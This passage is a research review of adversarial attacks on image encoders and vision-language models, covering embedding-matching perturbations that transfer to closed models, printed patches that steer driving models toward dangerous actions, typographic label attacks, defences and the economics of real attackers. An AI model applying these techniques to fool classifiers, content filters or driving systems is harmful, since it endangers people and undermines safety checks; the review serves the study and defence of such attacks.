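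Many models that answer in text reuse an image encoder of this kind. The encoder cuts the picture into tiles and produces an embedding for each. An adapter passes these embeddings to a language model, which writes the answer. The language model never receives the pixels, so an attacker who can steer the encoder's output can steer the answer.

A targeted attack starts from two pictures: x, the one to alter, and x_t, which shows what the model should report instead. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, write the problem as:

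**minimise over δ: Σ D(f_m(x + δ), f_m(x_t)), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε**

The sum runs over several public encoders f_m, and D measures the distance between two sets of embeddings. To make a model describe a dog as a bus, the attacker uses gradients to move the dog picture's embeddings towards those of a bus picture. With CLIP, the target can also be a caption, because pictures and captions share one embedding space.

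An untargeted attack needs even less. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the target's own image encoder, but not the language model, the question or the right answer. It pushes the altered picture's embeddings away from those of the clean picture. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports that attacking only the encoder takes much less memory and time, and still works well on several models.

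### When does a sentence count as wrong?

*Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) counts an untargeted attack as successful if the model's text differs from its answer for the clean picture, and a targeted one only if the text matches the attacker's sentence exactly. Taken literally, the first rule counts a change from "a dog on grass" to "a dog on a lawn" as a success, and the second counts an accurate paraphrase of the attacker's sentence as a failure.

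Studies of closed models often use another model as a judge. The target model captions both the altered picture and the target picture, and GPT-4o rates the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1. A score of about 0.5 or more counts as a success. The result depends heavily on that cut-off, as Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, found with their attack on GPT-5.4:

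| Cut-off | What the judge's instructions say about scores just above it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Related, but not highly similar | 75.4% |
| 0.5 | Same subject, with a different perspective or missing details | 44.5% |
| 0.7 | Same subject and core meaning | 26.8% |
| 0.9 | Nearly identical | 3.8% |

The lowest cut-off is too lenient, since a caption can pass without naming the target's subject. The highest may be too strict, because two accurate captions of the same photograph could differ enough to fail it.

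The judge may also give some models' captions higher scores whatever the picture shows. In the same study, four older attacks succeeded on at most 2% of pairs against 11 models, but on 9% to 16% against Gemma-3-27B. At the 0.3 cut-off, they succeeded on 54% to 68% against Gemma. Something about Gemma's captions, such as a stock opening, is a more likely cause of the higher similarity scores than the attacks working unusually well on it. Comparing the unaltered picture's caption with the target's would show how high the scores are without an attack.

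Yuan and colleagues also picked up to three nouns from the target caption and counted how many appeared in the model's answer, a measure that relies less on the judge's opinion. Human checks would be even better. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that automated judges greatly overestimated attack success compared with people, although it studied harmful text rather than image captions.

### Small changes transfer to closed models

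Jia and colleagues used five public models as surrogates: DINOv2, InternVL3-1B and three versions of CLIP. Their attack matches the picture to a target picture, both as a whole and in groups of similar tiles, giving less weight to groups with no good counterpart in the target. At each step it averages over copies with different brightness and colour balance, much as patch attacks average over viewing conditions.

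They tested 1,000 pairs of pictures on each model, with a budget of 16/255 and the 0.5 cut-off. These are some of the results on closed models:

| Model | Best earlier attack | Jia and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

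The newer GPT and Claude models were somewhat more resistant than their predecessors, and the newer Gemini model was somewhat less resistant. The other two versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra, had rates of 55.7% and 59.6%. These tests ran in August 2026 and don't cover GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4.

The measurements seem repeatable. Jia et al. and Yuan et al. both ran an earlier attack, M-Attack-V2, with different surrogates and slightly different prompts. They got 38.3% and 37.9%, respectively, on GPT-5.4, and 63.0% and 62.9% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A third study, *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), reports 69.2% for its own attack on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7.

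Jia and colleagues' attack succeeded 86.3% of the time on average across six open models. In the one family where the comparison is easy, a larger language model didn't reduce the success rate. It was 82.1% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 82.3% on the 72B version, which has about ten times the parameters.

These attacks need a large budget, though. Yuan and colleagues varied it on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, using 100 pairs, and averaged the results:

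| Budget | Average success |
|---|---|
| 4/255 | 4.0% |
| 8/255 | 28.3% |
| 16/255 | 60.0% |
| 32/255 | 80.0% |

At 4/255, the usual budget for ImageNet classifiers, the attack almost always failed. At 16/255 it often worked, but people can often see changes of that size. With a single CLIP model as the surrogate instead of three, success fell to 6% on GPT-5.4, 23% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 14% on Gemini 3 Flash.

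Simple image processing removes only part of the attack's effect. Jia and colleagues tested six defences on six closed models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8. The attack's average success rate fell from 85.5% to 80.3% with JPEG compression, 60.5% with a median filter and 58.7% with DISCO, a method that tries to remove the perturbation. This test used only 100 pairs, and its undefended rate is about ten points higher than the 75.0% for the same models on 1,000 pairs. Jia and colleagues had chosen the attack's settings using 100 pairs, which may explain some of the gap.

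### A thin X across the picture

There is much less evidence on few-pixel changes. In *XSPA*, Hu, Han and colleagues (2026) altered only the pixels on two crossing lines, 1,532 in a 384×384 picture, or about 1% of it. They optimised the changes on a CLIP model and tested 300 photographs on four encoders of the same type. Accuracy fell from 97% to 30% on OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and from 98% to about 64% on EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14, with the other two in between.

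The altered pictures also affected captions and answers from six older models, including LLaVA-1.5 and BLIP-2. In the worst case, the share of questions answered correctly fell by 44 percentage points.

This is still far from a one-pixel attack. Hu and colleagues changed over a thousand pixels and limited how much each one could change, whereas a few-pixel attacker can use any colour. Whether changing one to five pixels can change a current text-generating model's answer is still an open question.

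### Patches on walls, bus shelters and billboards

A printed patch can be designed to make a vision-language model answer with a chosen sentence. In *Spatial-Spectral Homogeneous Attacks on Physical-World Large Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Chen and Hu (2026) made such a patch from an ordinary picture, such as one of a dog, changing each colour value by up to 16/255 so that the model would answer "I don't know". Their search uses only the model's text output. It adds random noise to the patch, checks whether the answer gets closer in meaning to the target sentence, and combines the results to estimate how to change the patch next, with a limit of 10,000 queries.

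On photographs from the MS-COCO collection, the digital patches produced the exact sentence 84.7% to 87.5% of the time. The researchers also printed patches, stuck them up and took 100 photographs. The model's answer then matched the target sentence exactly 71.5% to 75.7% of the time and contained it 79.6% to 83.4% of the time. The sentence "I want to destroy the whole world together" worked almost as well as a target.

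These rates are surprisingly high for an attack that uses only text answers, so a replication by another group would be valuable. Even a 32×32 digital patch produced the exact sentence 80.7% of the time on LLaVA-1.5. The four targets, LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4, Flamingo and BLIP-2, all date from 2022 or 2023, so the results shouldn't be assumed to apply to current models.

In March 2026, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, compared patches on three driving models in the CARLA simulator. In one scene, a one-square-metre patch on a bus shelter was meant to make the model recommend accelerating towards a pedestrian on a crossing. In the other, a two-by-one-metre patch on a motorway billboard was meant to make it recommend turning right, into a concrete barrier. The table gives the share of video frames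 in which the model recommended the dangerous action:

| Model | Without the attack | Crossing | Motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8% | 73.1% | 79.2% |
| OmniDrive (Omni-L) | 5.1% | 71.8% | 75.6% |
| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 68.4% | 81.7% |

The patch also changed the models' descriptions. Dolphins mentioned the pedestrian in 92.3% of frames without the patch and 21.2% with it. LeapVAD still mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of attacked frames, but often recommended accelerating anyway.

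The effect is strikingly large, but the comparison between models is unreliable. OmniDrive has the lowest overall attack success in the table, yet the paper's analysis by distance describes it as the most vulnerable and LeapVAD as the most robust. The frame counts also look odd. At the stated speeds and distances, each patch would be in view for about three and a half seconds, or seven or eight frames at two per second, but the paper reports 8 to 12. Fernandez and colleagues compared the patches with normal scenes, not with random patterns of the same size, so any strange poster might produce some of the effect. They left tests with real displays for future work.

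### Light, viewpoint and difficult photographs

Hu and colleagues also ran three lighting attacks on their four CLIP-type encoders. A natural-light attack lowered accuracy by at most three percentage points, and a shadow attack lowered it by 3 to 16. A third attack, which optimises a more general change of illumination, lowered it by 14 to 51 points. Shadows did much less damage to these encoders than to the road-sign classifiers described earlier.

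The AdvDreamer viewpoint test described earlier used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so it doesn't show how GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 would do.

Some pictures are hard for models even without an attack. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (April 2026) tested 22 vision-language models on such pictures. One set, ImageNet-A, contains 7,500 unaltered photographs chosen because ResNet-50 classifiers got them wrong, although people recognise about 90% of them. Another contains pictures of animals made by an image generator from prompts such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day". A search program had evolved the prompts to produce pictures that a classifier would get wrong.

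CLIP chose the correct class out of ten for 38.25% of the generated animals. SigLIP2, a newer family of encoders from Google, did best in nearly all the tests. These results show that models can fail on unusual content as well as on deliberate changes such as adversarial perturbations.

### A written label can override the object

If someone sticks a note reading "cat" on a dog, CLIP may classify the dog as a cat. Gabriel Goh and colleagues described this in 2021, and researchers call it a typographic attack. The attacker can write the note by hand, without using gradients, queries or a surrogate model.

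CLIP is trained to pair web pictures with their captions, and the words in a picture often match its caption, so CLIP learns to read them. The written word "cat" therefore moves a picture's embedding towards the caption "a photo of a cat". A small-norm attacker needs hundreds of gradient steps to do the same. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which studies the attack on household robots, describes research that traced the effect to particular attention heads in CLIP's later layers. These heads copy information about text into the embedding of the whole picture.

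*SCAM* (2025) measured the effect with photographs of objects carrying misleading handwritten labels. The accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 fell from 99.1% without a label to 40.1% with one. Accuracy fell only to 74.9% for an encoder of the same design trained on different data, and to 84.1% for a SigLIP encoder. The average drop across 99 models was 26%.

Newer models that answer in text handle simple labels better, but struggle with text written to suit the picture. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, tested four of them. The table gives accuracy under attack:

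| Model | Photographed labels (SCAM) | Text planned to fit the scene (SceneTAP) | Misleading text written by a model (SELF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1% | 86.8% | 54.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 92.9% | 72.3% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.7% | 71.9% | 17.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.7% | 59.3% | 4.5% |

The questions differ between the columns, so some of the errors in the last column may come from harder questions. But editing the misleading text raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy in that column to 63.7%, so the text caused much of the drop in accuracy. GPT-4.1-mini is a small model from 2025, and its results don't show how the largest closed models of 2026 would do.

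The meaning of the words in an attacked picture affects the models more than how the words look. Lu and colleagues tested two models on 600 attacked pictures, and accuracy averaged 57.1%. Blurring, rotating or otherwise changing the look of the text raised the average only to 64.6%, while removing or changing the text's meaning raised it to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% for clean pictures.

*Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) shows that adding text to a picture can also correct a model's errors. The paper tested this on pictures that models had wrongly judged to be real or AI-generated, using text that supported the right answer. The most effective kind of text corrected 74% of one model's errors, 36 percentage points more than random text did.

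A developer can't simply stop a model from reading, because people use these models to read signs, charts and documents. Lu and colleagues' defence finds text that might affect the answer and replaces it with different, irrelevant words in each of two copies of the picture. If the model gives the same answer for both copies, the defence uses that answer. Otherwise it keeps the model's answer for the original picture. This corrected 68% to 75% of the errors that attacks had caused. But when Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to read the text to answer, the defence lowered its score by about a fifth.

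*Dyslexify* (2025) suppresses the responsible attention heads in CLIP itself, without retraining. In Lu and colleagues' tests, this raised one OpenCLIP model's accuracy on SCAM's photographed labels from 70.2% to 89.0%.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Longer reasoning has barely helped against small-norm attacks. Yuan and colleagues ran the same attack on three models with and without extended reasoning. With it, the attack's success rate went from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4, from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6, and from 50.8% to 51.0% on Gemini 3 Flash. They suggest that the attack corrupts the visual information before the reasoning starts, so the model reasons from false information.

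That explanation is plausible, but the test required only a description of the image, which takes little reasoning. A model that had to compare several parts of a picture, or check its answer against a second source, might benefit more.

In a different task from *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), LLaVA-1.5, which has no special robustness, described attacked pictures, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified them from the descriptions alone. Giving Claude more time to reason did not improve its robustness. OpenAI's o1, which received the pictures directly, was also far less accurate on attacked pictures than on clean ones. Adversarially trained vision-language models did better than either, even without extended reasoning.

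### Do robust image encoders help?

An adversarially trained encoder can protect the language model behind it, but how well depends on the training. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested several such encoders at a perturbation budget of 8/255. CLIP models fine-tuned for robustness gave only limited protection. Encoders adversarially trained at large scale on images and text together gave much more, and the scale of image-only training mattered less.

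The same study found that randomly transforming the input raised ordinary models' accuracy under attack from near zero to about that of the robust models. However, an attacker who expects the transformations can average over them. Jia and colleagues' attack already averages over changes in brightness and colour, and it kept most of its success against fixed filters.

Robustness to pixel noise also doesn't carry over to other problems. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, the robust versions of CLIP correctly classified 34.2% of the ImageNet-A photographs and 31.6% of a set of objects with misleading labels. Ordinary CLIP scored higher on both. The robust and ordinary models differ in other ways too, so training against noise may not be the only cause. But a developer who chose an encoder only for its accuracy under noise could end up with one that is more easily fooled by a handwritten label.

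## Which perturbations would a real attacker choose?

A real attacker wants a practical result, such as keeping a banned picture online, and will usually take the cheapest way to get it. Laboratory attacks mostly follow different rules: the attacker gets an image from a test set and may change it only within a norm budget. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked which real attackers face limits like these. They described five situations:

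| Situation | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given image, with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given image, with any changes that keep its content | Illegally streaming a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | A banned visitor in disguise, with guards watching |
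| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam that still has to advertise something |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks the owner's face |

Someone pirating a pay-per-view boxing match has to get it past software that compares uploads with copyrighted video. The viewers want to see the match without paying, so they will put up with cropping, a wide border or a recording of a television screen. Pirates were already using all these methods in 2018, and some hid films inside 360-degree videos.

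Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product where an attacker's only sensible option was an undetectable change, and found none. A subtle change can help because it is easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone notices. But an attacker who can't make a subtle change work can still try an obvious one.

### Cheaper ways to cause an error

Some papers on small perturbations use road signs as their motivating example. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a vandal can knock a stop sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. A driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras can simply hide the licence plate with a retractable cover or fake mud. These methods also stop a person from reading the plate in the photograph, which an adversarial pattern might not do.

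Putting a sticker on a stop sign does have one underrated advantage over removing the sign. Human drivers can still read it, so nobody may report it for weeks, while a missing sign endangers everyone and will probably be replaced quickly.

An attacker who can choose the starting image may not need a perturbation at all. The attacker can submit ordinary images until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Adversarial training can make this easier. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model gets about 0.5% of clean images wrong, so the attacker would need about 200 attempts on average. Bartoldson and colleagues' robust model gets 6.32% wrong, which reduces the average to about 16.

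Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with this part. He argued that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and use them on other models. One gradient step is enough to find an error in most undefended models, whereas a naturally misclassified photograph may be of no use to the attacker.

The choice of model therefore depends on how often attackers turn up. Suppose a share p of all images comes from small-norm attackers, and the ordinary model gets all of those wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues' model gets 73.71% of them right but loses 5.82 percentage points on the rest. It makes fewer errors overall if:

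**73.71 · p > 5.82 · (1 − p)**

This holds when p is above about 7.3%. If an error under attack is 100 times as bad as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 0.08%. A developer can therefore justify the robust model even when attacks are rare, but only if those attacks use small perturbations.

### Do small norms still make sense for security?

Researchers who study small-norm attacks can reply that a norm budget gives a precise minimum test. An attacker allowed to make large changes is also allowed to make small ones, so a model that fails at 8/255 is vulnerable to that attacker too, if the attacker can run the search. This reasoning works well for failures, but passing the test shows much less, because the same attacker can also make changes that exceed the budget.

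Gilmer and colleagues showed this on Mądry and colleagues' handwritten-digit model, which nobody had yet broken within its L∞ limit of 0.3. They changed only background pixels, leaving the digit and a margin around it alone, and accuracy fell to 0%. They also drew a straight line at a random angle across each image. This needed no access to the model's weights, and the median number of tries before an error was six.

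Small perturbations also expose flaws in what models learn, such as the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found. Gilmer and colleagues accept this as a reason to study them, and Goodfellow adds in a footnote that such basic research may help security later. This research answers the security objection only if the resulting fixes also work against other attacks. In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues thought the fixes did not, but training on L2 noise later helped against the six varied attacks in Kang and colleagues' test. None of those six involved cropping or covering part of the picture.

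The third argument for small norms is that they allow proofs. A proof needs an exact set of permitted changes, and nobody has a formula for "the content is still recognisable". But PatchCleanser's proof covers any pattern in a square of stated size, which is much closer to what someone with a printer might do. Other researchers have proved results for ranges of hue and rotation. The need for proofs is therefore a good reason to define the permitted changes exactly, but a weaker reason to keep them small.

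### Altered pictures on Chinese social media

In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) looked for perturbations that real advertisers were using. Two large Chinese platforms, Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, ban pornographic pictures, so spammers alter them to get adverts past the filters. The researchers collected about 4.04 million images between March and August 2018.

Their software kept images that contained text or a QR code, since an advert needs a way to reach the seller. It then located the people in each image and checked each person separately for explicit content, so that noise or stickers elsewhere would matter less. Finally, it ran four widely available filters, including Google's and Baidu's, and kept the images that got past at least one. This left 4,353 images, many of which used several techniques:

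| Technique | Share of the images |
|---|---|
| Visible noise | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the picture | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 24.9% |
| Blur | 19.0% |
| Colour changes, such as greyscale | 3.7% |
| An added texture, such as brick | 3.0% |
| Transparency and overlays | 1.0% |

About 36% of the images got past all four filters. Each filter alone missed between 60% and 72% of them, but these rates are inflated because the collection left out every altered image that all four filters caught.

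Yuan and colleagues also looked for high-quality images with almost invisible changes and found none. To check that their software could detect such images, they made 200 with Carlini and Wagner's attack against Yahoo's open-source filter. Yahoo's filter missed all 200, but their software caught 196.

This is good evidence that invisible changes were rare, but the search considered only images that beat all four filters, and a spammer on Tieba needs to beat only the one that Tieba uses. A perturbation computed for one filter might well not transfer to the other three, in which case the search would have excluded it.

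The total of 4,353 is also a little uncertain. In a test, the software wrongly flagged 21 of 250 ordinary images. At that rate it would have wrongly flagged more than 300,000 images in the full collection, so either the final images went through a further check or the test images were unusually hard.

The spammers reused their material heavily. In one campaign of 1,325 images, 1,238 were variants of the same picture, and 251 users posted another image a total of 4,171 times. The findings may not apply far beyond these platforms. A smaller search of 80,000 Twitter images found six examples, a rate about 14 times lower. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to China's stricter censorship.

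### Why bother with gradients?

Security staff at companies have told researchers that "real attackers guess". In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) checked this claim against the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. They found no incident caused by adversarial examples or gradients.

A security company shared data from its phishing detector, which uses image classifiers to spot fake login pages. In July 2022, the detector was unsure about some 9,000 phishing pages, most of which looked unlike anything in the training data. Two researchers examined 100 pages that seemed to use deliberate tricks. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) reports that 23 had a blurred logo, 20 used cropping, 11 stretched the logo and eight had an odd background pattern.

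The sample came from pages on which the detector was unsure. A well-optimised perturbation can make a model confidently wrong, and a page that did so would never have reached the people who checked the uncertain ones. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge how much remains unknown, and answer their own question about gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

Their economic argument is more convincing. Facebook's spam defence has several layers, each of which mixes machine learning with other techniques, and the early ones block attackers who send many queries. The final decision is delayed and combines several layers, so a spammer can't easily tell which change helped. White-box access is rarer still. However, attacks sometimes work with less information. Labsix's *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (2017) describes adversarial images built using scores for only a few likely classes,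 which is all that Google's commercial image service returned.

Counting queries also misses the attacker's own time. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, but the winners were the last to submit and the third-placed team was the first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. A simple way to include all the costs is:

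**cost per success = F/N + c/p**

The expected time to achieve N successes is F + Nc/p, where F is the setup time, c is the time per attempt and p is the chance that an attempt works. Suppose a hand edit needs no setup, takes 10 seconds and works one time in five, so each success takes an average of 50 seconds. An optimised attack might take an hour to set up, then one second per attempt with a 90% success rate. The optimised attack takes less total time if the attacker needs more than about 74 successes.

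By this reasoning, a campaign of 1,325 images could justify optimisation, but a spammer can automate blurring and rotation too. If each attempt takes a tenth of a second, the simple edit takes half a second per success, and the optimised attack takes more time in total however many images the campaign uses. Optimisation makes more sense when simple edits almost always fail, or when the attacker loses an account with each failure. Tieba had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 accounts in Yuan and colleagues' study by the end of August 2018.

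An attacker can also search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps the best, much as Square Attack does with images. Attackers who don't compute gradients may therefore still be optimising. Setting up such attacks has probably become easier since 2022, because a current coding agent can write and run a published attack for someone who doesn't understand it.

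*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues on the lack of evidence that real attackers use gradients. It concerns network intrusions, so it adds no new evidence about images.

### What do incident records show?

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, run by a US non-profit research organisation. It separates incidents from exercises by researchers, and labels each technique by how far it has got in practice. In the July 2026 version, changing an input by hand is "Realized", while white-box optimisation, black-box optimisation and transfer attacks are only "Demonstrated".

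The catalogue's incidents involving images mostly look nothing like a norm-bounded attack:

- **A tax office in Shanghai.** Two people fooled its face-recognition check by hijacking the camera feed, and used a shell company to collect $77 million with fake invoices.
- **Unemployment benefits in California.** A man filed at least 180 false claims and received at least $3.4 million. He put photographs of himself in wigs on fake driving licences, then wore the same wig in the selfie that the identity service ID.me asked for.
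- **Phishing pages.** These come from the same research as Apruzzese and colleagues' study. The altered logos got past the model that looks for copied brands, but other parts of the detector still flagged the pages.
- **ProKYC.** Criminals can buy this tool, which makes fake identity documents and selfie videos to open accounts at financial companies.

MITRE calls the Shanghai case an "adversarial attack", but it is one only in a broad sense, because the fraudsters replaced the camera's input. In the California case, the face matcher may have been right, because both photographs showed the same man. The system failed by accepting a forged licence. Only the phishing pages clearly fit the definition of an adversarial perturbation used here.

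Some of the exercises did use optimised image attacks. MITRE's own team fooled a commercial face-identification service with a physical attack, and a Microsoft team used an automated system that repeatedly altered an image until a new product misclassified it. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases like these and notes that it is often unclear who would want to carry out such attacks.

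MITRE depends on people to notice and report attacks, so the catalogue favours large frauds and cases that security companies want to publicise. A barely visible perturbation that worked would look like an ordinary model error, and a company that discovered one might not report it. The labels aren't fully reliable either, since MITRE lists as an incident a case in which outside researchers found exposed passwords and files at the face-recognition company Clearview AI. The records are evidence that simple methods work and make money, but we can't use them to estimate how rare sophisticated attacks are.

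### The five families compared

The table compares the perturbation families from the attacker's point of view. Entries marked † are judgements, and the others are based on the experiments in earlier sections, which mostly tested research models.

| Family | Access | Knowledge of the model | Effort per image | Reuse | Visibility | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-norm | Image file; printing weakens it | Weights, scores or a similar public model | Seconds to minutes of computing† | One pattern can work on many images | Low at 8/255, often noticed at 16/255 | Adversarial training |
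| Few-pixel | Image file† | Weights or scores | Thousands of queries for one pixel | Poor† | Stands out on plain backgrounds† | Filters; proofs for a few pixels |
| Patch | File or scene | Weights, answers or a similar public model | High for the design, low for each copy† | One pattern can work in many scenes | Usually obvious | Masking, with proofs for a stated size |
| Semantic | Image file† | None for simple edits | Often ten tries or fewer | Same edit, but results vary by image | Colour attacks obvious; rotation looks ordinary† | Training on the same edits |
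| Rendered | Object, light or camera | None for random poses | Low to move an object†; thousands of renders for a full search | Bad views often fool several models | Visible, but the photograph is genuine† | Training on more views |

No study has tested all five families against one product with the same attacker and the same budget of time and money, so any overall ranking is a judgement that depends on the attacker's situation.

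Someone trying to get an image past a content filter controls the whole file and needs only to keep its content, so cropping, rotation, blur and stickers are the obvious first choice. Yuan and colleagues' data support this directly, at least for Chinese platforms in 2018. Small-norm noise becomes attractive if the platform uses a public model, as the 200 test images against Yahoo's filter showed, and if picture quality matters to the buyer. The platform can train its filter on common edits, limit repeated uploads and let users report what gets through. These measures seem more urgent than robustness at 8/255, though this is a judgement.

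An attacker targeting a road sign can't touch the car's image file, which practically rules out few-pixel changes and makes small-norm noise a poor choice. Patches are possible, but published hiding attacks failed in 84 of 90 runs on commercial cars. Someone who wants to cause a crash would do better to remove the sign or put up a false one, and a plain picture of a stop sign on a billboard once stopped a Tesla. A sticker makes most sense for an attacker who wants people to keep trusting the sign. The failure rate was measured, but the attacker's preferences are guesses, because none of the incidents above involves a road sign.

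The case of a medical scan rests almost entirely on judgement. A clinic sends scans to an insurer that uses a model to decide whether to pay for treatment. The clinic has the image file and a motive to alter it, and a doctor may later inspect the scan, so a change that nobody can see would be useful. This case is closer to Gilmer and colleagues' indistinguishable situation than the other two are.

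Even so, a dishonest clinic could submit another patient's scan, or take several and send the one that looks worst. Neither attack requires knowledge of the model, and the image would pass a doctor's inspection because it is genuine. An insurer could make small-norm noise and few-pixel changes much harder by having the scanner digitally sign each file, so that any later edit is detectable. A signature wouldn't stop a clinic from scanning the wrong patient, so the insurer would also need to verify the identity of the person being scanned.
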